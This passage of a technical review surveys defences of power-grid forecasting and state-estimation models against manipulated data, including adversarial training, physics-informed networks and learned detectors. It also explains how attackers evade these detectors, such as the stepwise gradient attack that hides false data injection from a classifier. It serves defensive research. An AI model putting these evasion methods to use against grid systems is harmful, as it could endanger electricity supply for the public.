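Ordinary training minimises a model's error on unaltered data. It does not penalise the model for reacting strongly to small false changes in its inputs, and evasion attacks exploit this. Adversarial training penalises such reactions by training the model on inputs altered to raise its error as much as possible within the limits assumed for the attacker. Researchers have also tried averaging many models, adding the power-flow equations to the training loss, and building a conventional estimator into the network.

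### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average worst-case loss:

min_θ E [ max_δ ℓ(θ, u + δ, y) ],  with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

E is the average over the training samples, δ is the change to the inputs u, and y is the correct output. The inner maximisation is an evasion attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered data. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, carry out each training step as follows:

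1. Take a batch of past samples, each with inputs u and a known outcome y.
2. For each sample, search for the worst δ with projected gradient descent, which alters the inputs in a series of small moves.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs u + δ, still using the original outcome y.
4. Adjust the weights θ slightly to lower this loss.
5. Discard the altered inputs. The next step makes new ones from the original data, because a change in θ also changes which alterations do the most damage.

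Each move in the search takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 moves, so their training needed roughly 100 times the usual computation.

A linear forecast shows why this can reduce accuracy on clean data. If the forecast misses the true load by r, an attacker who can move every input by ε can increase the miss to

|r| + ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|,

where wᵢ is the weight of input i. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights. Suppose the trend model f = 2u₁ − u₂ typically misses by 2 kW, while the simpler model f = u₁, which repeats the latest reading, misses by 4 kW. Their worst errors are 2 + 3ε and 4 + ε. With ε = 0.5 kW the trend model is still better, at 3.5 against 4.5 kW. With ε = 5 kW it is much worse, at 17 against 9 kW, and adversarial training would choose the simpler model even though its clean error is twice as large.

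Keeping the outcome y unchanged in step 3 has a similar effect. Training a load forecaster on altered temperatures paired with the original demand makes it react less to temperature, including when the weather really changes.

### Wind power forecasts

Heinrich and colleagues tested two models on recorded wind power data, without modelling a power network. The first forecasts a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours, using its output over the last 12 hours and one predicted wind speed for each hour of the forecast. They trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian wind farms. The second is a convolutional neural network that forecasts Germany's onshore wind power. Its input for each forecast hour is five maps of predicted wind speed, each with 8,500 grid cells.

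The attacker had white-box access and could change every wind speed by up to about 0.5 metres per second. A real change of that size would alter a common turbine's output by at most 10% of capacity, according to its power curve. The errors below are root-mean-square errors as a share of installed capacity.

| Model | Training | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
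| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single wind farms | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single wind farms | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

The 46% error is far larger than the turbine's power curve could justify, so most of it comes from a flaw in the model. The experiments with false temperatures could not separate such a flaw from a justified response to the changed input. Random noise of the same size as the attack left the German model's average error almost unchanged at 5.22%, even when the worst of 100 draws was chosen for each sample.

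Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference between the two models. The wind farm model uses eight predicted wind speeds, while the German model uses 42,500 for each forecast hour. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument that the effect of many small coordinated changes grows with the number of inputs. By the same reasoning, a feeder forecast that uses readings from hundreds of meters would benefit more from adversarial training than one that uses a few weather variables.

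Adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy only if attacks are frequent enough. For the German model, it adds 0.98 percentage points of error on clean data and removes 38.41 points under attack. It therefore lowers the average error if attacks affect more than 0.98/(0.98 + 38.41), or 2.5%, of all hours, which is about nine days a year. For the wind farms, it adds 0.34 points on clean data and removes 0.31 under attack, so attacks would have to affect more than half of all hours. These thresholds assume that harm is proportional to the size of the error. If large errors do disproportionate harm, adversarial training is worthwhile at a lower rate of attack.

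Heinrich and colleagues also tested attacks that pull the forecast towards a chosen curve. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the forecast error rises relative to its level without an attack, and as the forecast approaches the attacker's curve. The German model scored at most 0.01 after ordinary training and 0.69 to 0.79 after adversarial training. Its lowest score after adversarial training was 0.46, against an attacker who tried to keep the forecast between 25% and 50% of capacity. Some individual targeted attacks still succeeded.

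The raw errors are better evidence than the score. The score divides the attacked error by the model's own clean error, which makes the retrained model look slightly better than it is. With an attacked error of 7.77%, the accuracy part of the score would be 0.78 for a clean error of 6.22%, but only 0.62 for a clean error of 5.24%.

These tests are adaptive in that the attacker used the gradients of the retrained model. Heinrich and colleagues used enough search steps that doubling the number did not make the attack more successful. But they trained and tested with the same search method and ε. A search without gradients, like the one Liu and Shu used against state estimators, might find errors that this one missed.

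### Solar and load forecasts

Tang (2021), in *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, found that adversarial training gave only "a limited protection" to a neural network that forecasts solar intensity from recorded weather data from Zhejiang, China. Tang attacked the network using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent with white-box access. Kortmann and Cramer summarise the solar results, like those for wind, as a gain in robustness and a loss of accuracy.

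Tang's attacker also altered the month, day, hour and minute. An operator can check these against a clock, so the test includes changes that a real attacker could hardly hide. Alterations made for the neural network also misled a lasso regression, a linear model whose training sets the weights of less useful inputs to zero, so switching to a simpler model is not a sufficient defence.

For load forecasting, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat the choice of training attacks as a setting to tune. In a simulation study, they compared attack models and configurations to balance robustness with accuracy on clean data. Their method has no separate step for finding outliers. The retraining that Xu and Teng tested against missing weather data also reduced accuracy on clean data, adding just under one percentage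 point to the error.

A common objection is that training data cannot include every possible attack. Falas and colleagues raise it for state estimation, where attacks vary in location, access, strength and intent. The min-max formula partly addresses this objection, because if the largest error within the budget is small, every attack within the budget causes a small error, whatever its goal. This is why training on untargeted attacks also protected the German wind model against targeted ones. The argument holds only if the search finds the worst case, and it does not cover attacks outside the budget. For example, a model trained on wind speeds that are wrong by 0.5 metres per second may still fail when wind speeds are missing.

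### Averaging over many models

Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over model weights that fit the data, rather than a single θ. The forecast is the average of the forecasts from K models drawn from this distribution. *Robust load forecasting towards adversarial attacks via Bayesian learning* (2022) applies this approach to load forecasting. Bayesian adversarial training combines Bayesian learning with altered training data.

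Averaging helps when the models have different weaknesses. Let gₖᵢ be the sensitivity of model k to input i. For small changes, an attacker with budget ε can move the average forecast by

ε Σᵢ |(1/K) Σₖ gₖᵢ|,

which is never more than the average of the shifts that the attacker could cause in the separate models. For example, suppose one model computes 3u₁ − u₂ and another computes u₁ + u₂. With ε = 1, an attacker can move their forecasts by 4 and 2. Their average is 2u₁, which the attacker can move by only 2. When both inputs really rise by 1, each model and the average all rise by 2, so averaging has reduced the sensitivity to false changes without weakening the response to this real one.

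If both models computed 3u₁ − u₂, averaging them would change nothing. Such shared weaknesses are a concern because alterations often transfer between models trained on similar data. The stacked estimator that Afrin and Ardakanian attacked combined three networks and still failed, but the bound above does not apply to it because it used regression instead of plain averaging.

An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient of the average forecast, or of the average over many sampled models if the operator draws new ones for each forecast. The operator's computation also grows with K, because every forecast requires K runs.

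### Distributionally robust training

The budgets so far limit the change to each sample separately. Distributionally robust training instead limits the average change over the whole dataset, so it also prepares the model for an attacker who alters a few samples heavily and leaves the rest alone. With 100 samples and an average squared change of 1, the attacker could move every sample by 1 or a single sample by 10.

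Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *Gauss-Newton Unrolled Neural Networks and Datadriven Priors for Regularized PSSE with Robustness*, applied this to a state estimator for a simulated 118-bus transmission system with recorded load data. Their starting point is the usual iterative solver, known as Gauss-Newton when it minimises squared residuals. To the squared residuals they add a penalty for implausible states:

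‖z − h(x)‖² + λ‖x − D(x)‖².

D is a neural network that maps a rough estimate to a more plausible state, and λ sets how strongly it pulls. One solver step then has the form

xₖ₊₁ = Aₖz + BₖD(xₖ) + bₖ.

A conventional solver recomputes the matrices Aₖ and Bₖ and the vector bₖ from the derivatives of h at every step, which requires inverting a matrix. Yang and colleagues instead "unroll" six steps into a neural network. Each block of layers performs one step, and training determines its matrices along with the weights of D. The trained estimator needs no inversion and always takes six steps. It also uses the power network's layout, because D passes information along the network's lines.

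To make this estimator robust, they look for altered measurements ζ that maximise

ℓ(θ, ζ, x) − γ‖ζ − z‖²

for each training sample, then train on ζ. The constant γ is a price on change. If the loss rises by g for each unit of change in a measurement, the best change is g/(2γ), so a higher price gives a smaller alteration. A duality theorem connects this price to the limit on the average change.

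In practice, Yang and colleagues take a single gradient step from ζ = z. The squared distance has zero slope at that point, so γ does not affect the step, and the step size alone determines the alteration. The method then reduces to training on a one-step gradient attack, and the theorem no longer guarantees protection against every permitted distribution.

They altered the test data with the same one-step formula. In their plots of voltages at one bus over time and at 20 buses at one moment, the robust estimator followed the true values more closely than three other neural networks. The four networks differ in design, so the plots do not show how much of the improvement came from robust training. An attack that took several steps, or changed only some of the measurements, would be a more independent test.

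### Adding the power-flow equations to the loss

A physics-informed neural network is trained with two losses. The data loss measures how far its estimates are from the true voltages in the training examples, and the other loss is based on the power-flow equations. Both are used only in training, so the network does not check its estimates against the equations in operation.

Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, minimise

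λ_d·d + λ_p·p + λ_c·c,

where the three weights add up to 1. The data loss d is the mean squared error of the estimated voltages. The power-flow loss p is the mean squared error of the currents entering the network at each bus. To compute these currents, they multiply the voltages by the admittance matrix Y, which describes how easily current flows along each line. The last term, c, covers known constants such as a generator's regulated voltage.

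Since the currents are YV, the power-flow loss measures Y(V_est − V_true), which is the same voltage error that the data loss measures, but weighted by Y. Suppose two buses are joined by a single line of admittance y. If both estimated voltages are 0.01 too high, the current between the buses is still correct and the power-flow loss is zero. If one is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the current is wrong by 0.02y. The data loss is the same in both cases. The power-flow loss therefore penalises errors that distort the flows, and the data loss is needed to determine the overall voltage level.

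Falas and colleagues tried all 66 combinations of the three loss weights in steps of 0.1, with ten trials each. Networks trained without the data loss did poorly, while most of the good ones used a data-loss weight of 10 to 20%. At about 34 seconds per training run, the search takes more than six hours for a 14-bus system.

On clean data from simulated transmission systems, the best physics-informed network had 57% lower error than an ordinary neural network on the 14-bus system and 83% lower error on the 118-bus system. The attack test biased the real and reactive power readings of one bus by 10%, then 20%, then 30%. In this test, the physics-informed network trained only on clean data had up to 93% lower error than the ordinary one on the 14-bus system and up to 76% lower error on the 118-bus system.

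The attack's size and location were fixed in advance and did not depend on the estimator, so the attack was not adaptive. On the 118-bus system, the advantage over the ordinary network was no larger under attack than on clean data. Much of the better result there may therefore reflect a more accurate estimator. The 14-bus result is stronger evidence of robustness, since the advantage grew under attack from 57% to as much as 93%.

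### Learning the weights during training

In their 2026 study, Falas and colleagues let training choose the weights. There are four losses, for real power, reactive power, voltage magnitude and phase angle, and each loss Lₘ has an adjustable scale σₘ. Training minimises

Σₘ [ Lₘ/(2σₘ²) + ln σₘ ].

For a given Lₘ, the best choice is σₘ² = Lₘ, so the effective weight is proportional to 1/Lₘ. A loss of 4 and a loss of 0.01 then contribute equally to the total, whereas the larger would dominate with equal fixed weights. The logarithm stops training from ignoring all the losses by making every σₘ huge. An extra penalty applies if the combined weight of the two power losses falls below that of the voltage and angle losses.

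They trained the network only on clean data from a simulated 118-bus transmission system, then falsified power readings in three areas of 10 to 16 buses each. The attacker knew the grid model and could change each reading by up to 75%. A stricter version of the attack also kept the mismatch in the power equations at each bus close to its original value.

The adaptive network's error was 55% lower than that of a network with fixed weights, averaged over both versions of the attack and all three areas. The improvement was 38% for the basic attack and 61% for the stricter one, and ranged from 17% to 76% in individual cases. A third network, which used the final learned weights from the start, did even worse than the fixed-weight network, and the adaptive network's error was 72% lower than its error. The timing of the weight changes seems to matter, since the loss terms for power dominated the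 first 20 or so passes through the data and those for voltage and angle dominated later.

This attack is more demanding than a preset bias, but it is not adaptive either, because it does not use the neural network. The 55% figure therefore measures robustness against only one family of attacks. A test that maximises the network's own error under the same physical constraints is still needed.

The power-flow loss can also help only to a limited extent here, because the false readings nearly satisfy the power-flow equations. An estimate closer to the truth must therefore come from patterns of normal operation in the training data. A real change in the network's state would produce the same readings, and an estimator that stays closer to the original state under attack would then have a larger error. A fair evaluation would therefore also test the estimator on real changes of the same size.

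In their 2025 study, Falas and colleagues also tested real increases in load, though not with the same trained network as in the attack tests. They first trained a physics-informed network and an ordinary one on a generator shutdown in the 14-bus system. The physics-informed network's error was about 24% lower than the ordinary network's when load increased by 9%, but only 8% lower when load increased by 18%. Both gains are far smaller than the 93% under attack.

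### Feeders without a reliable network model

Both studies by Falas and colleagues assume that the admittance matrix is known and that readings of real and reactive power exist at every bus. Few feeders meet either condition, and pseudo-measurements would have to replace most of the readings.

An error in the network model affects both losses, because the voltages treated as true in the training examples usually come from the same model. If the recorded resistance and reactance of a line are 20% too low, a real voltage drop of 5% appears as about 4% in the training data. The power-flow loss cannot reveal this error because it uses the same wrong values. Even without an attack, the estimate is then off by about 1% of nominal voltage, which is large when the permitted band is 5% either side of nominal.

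Switching also complicates adversarial training for state estimators. When a crew transfers customers to another feeder, the admittance matrix Y changes, and the relation between power and voltage that the estimator learned from the old layout no longer holds. An operator could train the estimator on several layouts, but it would then need the current layout as an input. Adversarial training of a load forecaster avoids this problem because it requires only past inputs and outcomes.

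### A robust estimator as a network layer

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, place a complete estimation problem inside a neural network. Their layer minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ |zᵢ − hᵢ(x)|

instead of the sum of squares. Absolute values limit the influence of a single bad reading. If three instruments measure the same voltage as 1.00, 1.01 and 1.30, least squares gives their mean, 1.103, while least absolute values gives their median, 1.01. Robust regression protects load forecasts from falsified histories in a similar way.

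The power-flow equations contain products of voltages, which make this problem hard to solve reliably. Ding and colleagues treat each product as a separate variable, so the equations become linear, and add one inequality per line to keep the products consistent with each other. Every local minimum of the simplified problem is a global minimum. Its optimality conditions also determine how the solution changes with a measurement weight wᵢ, so gradient training can adjust the weights. Further layers convert the solution into voltages.

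They tested the design on eight simulated networks, including distribution feeders with 33 and 136 buses. All readings had small errors, and a random 15% or 30% of them had additional errors with a standard deviation 30 times as large. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated state on the two feeders.

| Estimator | 33 buses, 15% outliers | 33 buses, 30% outliers | 136 buses, 15% outliers | 136 buses, 30% outliers |
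|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation layer | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.115 | 0.182 |
| Physics-informed network | 0.0007 | 0.0147 | 0.084 | 0.049 |

The optimisation layer was more accurate in only one of the four cases. The physics-informed network's error on the larger feeder fell when the share of outliers doubled, which suggests that variation between training runs affects the error at least as much as the outliers do.

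With 15% outliers, a conventional solver for the same absolute-value problem had an error of about 0.000001 on both feeders. An ordinary convolutional network trained on voltages alone had an error of 0.00002 or less. These results give little reason to use the more complicated design on these feeders.

Ding and colleagues instead emphasise that their layer had much smaller measurement residuals than the other neural networks on most of the eight systems. But a small residual is not evidence of an accurate state, because false data injection can corrupt the state estimate while keeping residuals small. Even the true state has large residuals at readings that contain large errors. Their residual measure also includes the learned weights, so training can lower it by shrinking the weights without improving the fit.

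Random outliers are a much weaker test than an attack. If an attacker alters two of the three instruments in the example to read 1.05, the median is 1.05. More generally, in the linear case, adding a = Hc to the measurements moves both the least-absolute-value and least-squares estimates by exactly c. Ding and colleagues also simulated communication failures by setting all the readings at 15% of the buses to zero. This pattern is more structured than random noise, but no attacker chose it to mislead the estimator.

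### Comparing the defences

The studies use different data and different attacks, so comparing their percentages does not show which method works best. The conditions under which each result holds are easier to compare.

| Method | What it assumes | Effect on clean accuracy | Added computation | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The budget covers the real attack | Error 3 to 19% higher for wind | About 100 times the training | White-box gradient attacks on the retrained model |
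| Averaging models | The models have different weaknesses | Depends on the models | K runs per forecast | Attacks on load forecasts |
| Distributionally robust training | A limited average change | No separate figure | About one extra gradient per training step | The one-step attack used in training |
| Power-flow loss | A correct network model | Error 57 to 83% lower than an ordinary network | 660 training runs to choose fixed weights | Preset bias, and false states chosen without the neural network |
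| Optimisation layer | A correct network model | Less accurate than a direct solver on two feeders | 12 to 20 times the training time of a physics-informed network on feeders | Random outliers and missing readings |

Adversarial training is the only method in the table with a clear loss of clean accuracy, but it was also tested the hardest. The reduction from 46% to 8% for the German wind model was measured against an attacker who used the defended model's gradients. The physics-informed networks were more accurate on clean data, so an operator with a good model of its grid has reason to use a physics-informed network even if it expects no attacks. Their robustness to an attacker who targets the neural network itself is unknown.

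Most of the computation happens before the model enters service, so it is a smaller obstacle than the table may suggest. The optimisation layer is also slower in operation than a physics-informed network, taking about 38 milliseconds per estimate on the 136-bus feeder compared with 0.05 milliseconds. A conventional solver takes 167 milliseconds. All three are fast enough for a feeder whose state is estimated every 15 minutes, so speed alone is little reason to replace the solver there.

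The methods can also be combined. A physics-informed estimator could be trained on false states chosen to maximise its error, subject to the physical constraints that Falas and colleagues impose on their attacker. For a distribution feeder, the attacker would alter live voltage readings and pseudo-measurements within separate limits, and the test set would include genuine load changes of the same size. The experiment would measure how much the training protects the estimator from attack and how much it weakens the estimator's response to genuine load changes.

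## Experiments with detecting and repairing manipulated data

A utility that cannot retrain its forecaster or state estimator can add a second model to look for altered inputs. The utility then has to decide what to do with the data this model flags. Discarding the data leaves the operator without a fresh forecast, so some designs try to restore the original values.

### How learned detectors work

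The residual test checks whether measurements agree with each other, so it can miss false data injection that is consistent with a possible but false state. A learned detector can catch some of these attacks because it checks whether measurements resemble normal operation, and the false state may be unusual.

One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Trained only on normal data, it reconstructs normal measurements well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. Other detectors compare values that should agree, such as a forecast and the reading that follows, or two forecasts made from different parts of the same data. A classifier instead learns from measurement vectors labelled "normal" or "false" and estimates the probability that a new vector is false.

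All of these detectors are models fitted to data, so an attacker can try to mislead them too. The DeepForge study evaded an autoencoder, but most published experiments attack classifiers.

### Attacks on classifiers of measurement vectors

*Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier on 30,000 simulated measurement vectors from a 118-bus transmission system. Half of the vectors contained false data of the form Hc, which leaves the residual unchanged. The classifier detected 98.6% of the false vectors in its test set.

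The attacker had white-box access to the classifier, knew H and controlled 75 to 90 of the 186 meters. Starting from a false vector z + Hc, the attack repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the measurements.
2. Set the gradient to zero at meters outside the attacker's control.
3. Project the result onto the changes that leave the residual as it was.
4. Take a small step in that direction, and stop once the classifier outputs "normal".

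This cut the detection rate to between 0.9% and 18.9%, depending on the number of meters and the step size. But the extra change that hid the false data was large, averaging from about half to nearly the full size of the final false data. An attacker would still have caused a wrong estimate, but not the particular false state they had intended.

### Detectors that locate the altered meters

Some detectors classify each meter separately, so an operator can discard only the altered readings. In *LESSON*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to do this on simulated transmission systems with 14, 30 and 118 buses. The networks labelled more than 99% of meters correctly, and in 93.1 to 97.6% of measurement vectors they labelled every meter correctly.

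The attacker again had white-box access to the detector and knew the grid model. To hide false data of the form Hc, the attacker adds a second change Hζ and adjusts ζ to minimise

Σᵢ max(0, sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the detector's score for meter i and a positive score means "altered". The sum reaches zero when every meter looks normal. To preserve the intended error, the attacker keeps ζ at zero for the state variables that c already changes and adjusts only the others. This avoids the drawback of the attack by Li and colleagues.

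This most demanding version succeeded in every case tested on the 118-bus system when the false data were small. With the largest false data, its success rate on that system fell to 42%. On the two smaller systems, it succeeded in more than 60% of cases.

These results depend on allowing large perturbations. The second change could shift each voltage angle by up to one radian, or about 57 degrees, and an operator might notice an estimate that far from normal. Halving the limit made little difference, but Tian and colleagues expect a limit of 0.01 radians to reduce success to nearly zero in many cases.

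They also tested an attacker who could not reach half of the additional meters, and the attack succeeded less often. They set the changes at those meters to zero, so the changes as a whole no longer had the form Hζ. The altered readings might therefore have failed the residual test even when they misled the detector.

### Padding the input at random

Li and colleagues tried several known defences before proposing their own. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, so that the second is less sensitive to small changes. Under attack, the distilled classifiers never detected more than 58% of false vectors. Adversarial training gave detection rates of 6 to 69% and took 650 seconds instead of 10. A separate network trained to recognise evasive vectors failed to learn the task, probably because those vectors are valid examples of false data injection.

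Their own defence makes the position of the readings unpredictable. It lengthens each vector from m to P entries by adding P − m zeros, some before the readings and the rest after them, and draws a new position each time. There are P − m + 1 possible positions. If an alteration worked for only one of them, the detection rate would be

1 − 1/(P − m + 1).

Three padding zeros give four possible positions and a theoretical detection rate of 75%. In the experiment, the first one or two zeros raised the detection rate sharply, and further zeros added less. The results did not follow the formula exactly, because some alterations worked for several positions. Without an evasion attack, the padded classifiers detected about 95% of false vectors, slightly fewer than the original classifier.

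The attacker could know how the defence worked but not which position it would draw. It optimised each alteration for a single position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise over many positions at once, but did not test this. With four positions, such an attack needs only four gradients per step instead of one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated a randomised defence for image classifiers with a similar attack.

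*Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riya, Hoque et al., 2023) trained the classifier on several random paddings of every sample, so that longer padding would not reduce its accuracy. The experiments used simulated transmission systems with 14 to 300 buses. The attacks added different kinds of noise, selected for their effect on an undefended model and not optimised against the padding. Noise does not generally have the form Hc that evades the residual test, so that test might catch the larger alterations without a neural network.

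A later version, described in *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026), replaces the zeros with made-up readings drawn from the past distributions of the measurements that matter least to the classification. The table shows how often each classifier detected attacks on the same four simulated systems.

| System | No defence | Adversarial training | Zero padding | Made-up readings |
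|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 35.1% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| 30-bus | 30.4% | 58.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| 118-bus | 39.7% | 60.1% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 300-bus | 40.0% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 96.1% |

Padding with made-up readings did better on two systems and padding with zeros did better on the other two, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from the more complicated scheme. The attacker knew the model and its training data but not the padding. The researchers argue that a white-box attacker could exploit the fixed zeros, but they did not test this, and they left adaptive attacks for future work.

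The mathematical argument for the defence does not hold. The argument is that the padding, represented as extra columns in H, changes the set of undetectable alterations. But the extra columns only enlarge that set. Any combination of the original columns of H is still a combination of the columns after more are added, so every alteration that passed the residual test before would still pass. Any protection has to come from the classifier's uncertain input.

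### Anomaly detectors for household consumption

An attacker could also manipulate demand itself, by switching on many internet-connected appliances at once. The meter readings are then correct, but the consumption is abnormal. Madabhushi and Dewri, in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, tested detectors for this on recorded data from three households, without a network model. A neural network predicts the next reading from the previous 60, and the detector computes

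s = |prediction − reading| / (average past error).

A high score triggers an alarm. The attacker adds between 1 and 100 kW to some or all of the readings, without knowing the detector or optimising against it.

With ordinary training, a simple feed-forward network detected only 55% of the attacked readings and raised false alarms on 48% of the normal ones. Once the high readings from the surge entered its input, the network predicted more high readings, so the difference between predicted and received readings became too small to trigger the alarm.

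To prevent this, Madabhushi and Dewri altered the latest reading in 5% of the training samples by 4 to 13 kW and left the correct answer unchanged. They chose the direction of each change to lower the loss, whereas standard adversarial training raises it. On the household from the training dataset, the feed-forward network then detected 98.6% of attacked readings, with false alarms on about 5% of normal ones. When the added load rose gradually, it detected only about 80%.

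Adversarial training did not help every model. The detection rate of a long short-term memory network rose from 51% to 95% with the single-step method but fell to 45% with the iterated one. A third network, combining convolutional and long short-term memory layers, detected 96% without adversarial training and barely changed with it. For the feed-forward network, random alterations helped about as much as gradient-based ones, so the benefit may come largely from training it to ignore sudden jumps.

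Ignoring jumps can cause false alarms. After training, the feed-forward network never predicted more than 5 kW, so a resident who plugs in a 7 kW car charger can look like an attacker. With readings every minute, even a 5% false alarm rate means 72 false alarms a day for each household.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one window of data in 10,000 is altered, and a detector catches 99% of altered windows and raises false alarms on 1% of clean ones. A million windows then contain 100 altered ones, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

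Catching the one altered window that the detector still misses would hardly change this figure. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Experiments with equal numbers of clean and altered samples don't show this problem, because even a detector with many false alarms looks precise when half of the samples are altered.

### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

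Pretrained forecasting models accept inputs of different lengths. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun et al., 2025) uses this to detect manipulated inputs. The method splits a window of past values into shorter series, for example by taking every second value, and forecasts from each one. Forecasts from clean data should have similar shapes. An attacker's changes depend on the exact sequence, so dropping some of the altered values tends to make the forecasts disagree. The detector raises an alarm if the average correlation between forecasts falls below a threshold, which the operator sets using clean data alone.

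They tested three pretrained models on recorded data: transformer oil temperatures in China, demand in northern Illinois and national consumption in Romania. In the main tests, the detector rejected 0 to 7.2% of clean windows and missed 0 to 8.7% of altered ones. Each test had only about 66 to 134 clean windows. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in 100 clean windows, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, 300 times the rate needed in the example above.

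Most of the tests used a black-box attack on the forecaster. Ma and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on TimesFM with the Illinois data, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the forecaster but did not optimise against the detector. The detector missed at most 1% of these attacks. In a test they describe as adaptive, the attacker altered only 40% of the values, and the detector missed 1%. This attack did not target the detector's decision rule either.

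An attacker who did so would look for a change that moves all the forecasts in the same way, because the correlation ignores a forecast's overall level. For example, forecasts of 100, 120 and 90 kW and of 80, 96 and 72 kW have a correlation of exactly 1, although the second is 20% lower. Measuring the distance between forecasts instead would catch that case, but not one in which every shortened input gives the same low forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that scaling a whole forecast was easier than changing a few hours of it, so this kind of attack is worth testing.

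Ma and colleagues argue that choosing the sampling pattern at random makes the detector hard to target, but the operator keeps the pattern after choosing it, and an attacker could optimise over the few likely ones. They also tested a threshold that adapts to recently accepted windows. On the Illinois data it reduced missed attacks from 6.8% to 3.9%, but an attacker could shift it gradually with windows that the detector accepts.

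### Six specialist detectors

In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine several kinds of evidence to detect manipulated data, then try to repair the rejected windows. Their detector has six specialist models. One uses the time of the forecast, two use forecast statistics, one uses entropy measures and one uses forecast errors. The sixth checks whether the input stops looking suspicious when it is smoother or shorter.

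Since the true future load is unknown, the detector also forecasts the later part of the input window from the earlier part and compares the result with the readings already received. A coordinating model combines the six scores and accepts or rejects the window. All seven models learn together by trial and error, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and computing time.

The study used recorded hourly loads from US regions, Romania and individual electricity customers, without a network model. It measured detection by F1, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Half of the test windows were altered, so flagging every window would score 0.67. The best version of the detector scored above 0.91 on every dataset and attack, while other versions scored as low as 0.78.

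The best method tested for combining the six scores detected 96.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean windows. At those rates, if only one window in 10,000 were altered, about 0.4% of alarms would be real and F1 would fall below 0.01.

The same two methods altered the training and test data. One queries the forecaster to find damaging changes, and the other generates realistic anomalies. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its calibrated settings. Neither method uses this knowledge to optimise its alterations against the detector, so the F1 scores do not measure performance against an adaptive attack.

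### What repair must preserve

If attacks were rare, nearly all rejected windows would be clean. A repair method must therefore do little damage to real data, including unusual data. For example, air conditioning raises demand during a heatwave, and a repair that smooths this rise away would make the forecast too low when the network has the least spare capacity.

Shi and colleagues use a wavelet transform, which separates slow trends from faster variations. In its simplest form, the transform replaces readings of 100 and 110 kW with their average, 105 kW, and each reading's distance from that average, 5 kW. Shrinking the distance by 3 kW and reversing the transform gives 103 and 107 kW. Repeating the step on the averages adds another level, which separates slower variations. The method uses four levels and shrinks the variations at each by a different amount.

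The repair does not change the trend, so it preserves the slow rise in demand over several days of heat. With hourly readings and four levels, the slowest variations that the method can shrink have periods of roughly 16 to 32 hours. This range includes the daily cycle, so too much shrinking would flatten the afternoon peak. If an attacker raises the readings gradually over many days, most of the false increase is also part of the trend and remains after the repair.

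To decide how much to shrink, the method finds the most similar clean window in the same customer's history and adjusts the repair towards it. If the closest match is too different, a gate blocks the repair, and the operator uses a simple forecast that assumes recent load will persist. The gate reduced the share of repairs that made the forecast worse from 5.4% to 2.1%.

Repair worked less well under unusual conditions. After a seasonal shift, the gate allowed 72.6% of repairs, and 8.4% of those made the forecast worse. For rare events, it allowed 55.1%, and 9.7% of those made the forecast worse. The average reduction in input error also fell, from 61.8% under normal seasonal conditions to 29.4% for rare events. A utility facing its first severe heatwave would be in this position, because its records contain no similar day.

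Across the main tests, repair cut the input error by 35 to 83%. The error is the sum of squared differences from the clean window, divided by the clean window's variation around its average. A flat line at that average would score 1. The repaired error was above 1 in all six combinations of dataset and attack, so the repaired windows were still further from the clean ones than a flat line would be. In the case with the 83% reduction, the error fell from 11.5 to 1.9.

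The high errors before repair also show that many of the alterations were large, and a subtler attack might be harder to detect. In some cases, the forecasts recovered better than the inputs. With US regional data and the query attack, repair reduced the error in one model's forecast, measured against its forecast from clean data, from 0.83 to 0.42.

Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics processor. A standard for communication within substations sets a limit of 16 milliseconds, which also has to cover sending the message, so the worst case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for sending. A much longer delay is acceptable for a forecast from hourly data.

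### An agent that audits logs

Altered data may also leave traces in equipment logs, which take people a long time to read. Shi and colleagues tested a separate auditing agent based on Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. It searches the logs of several devices for four named types of attack and must cite specific entries for each finding. The system drops any finding whose time, device and log line do not match the original log. A person then decides what to do.

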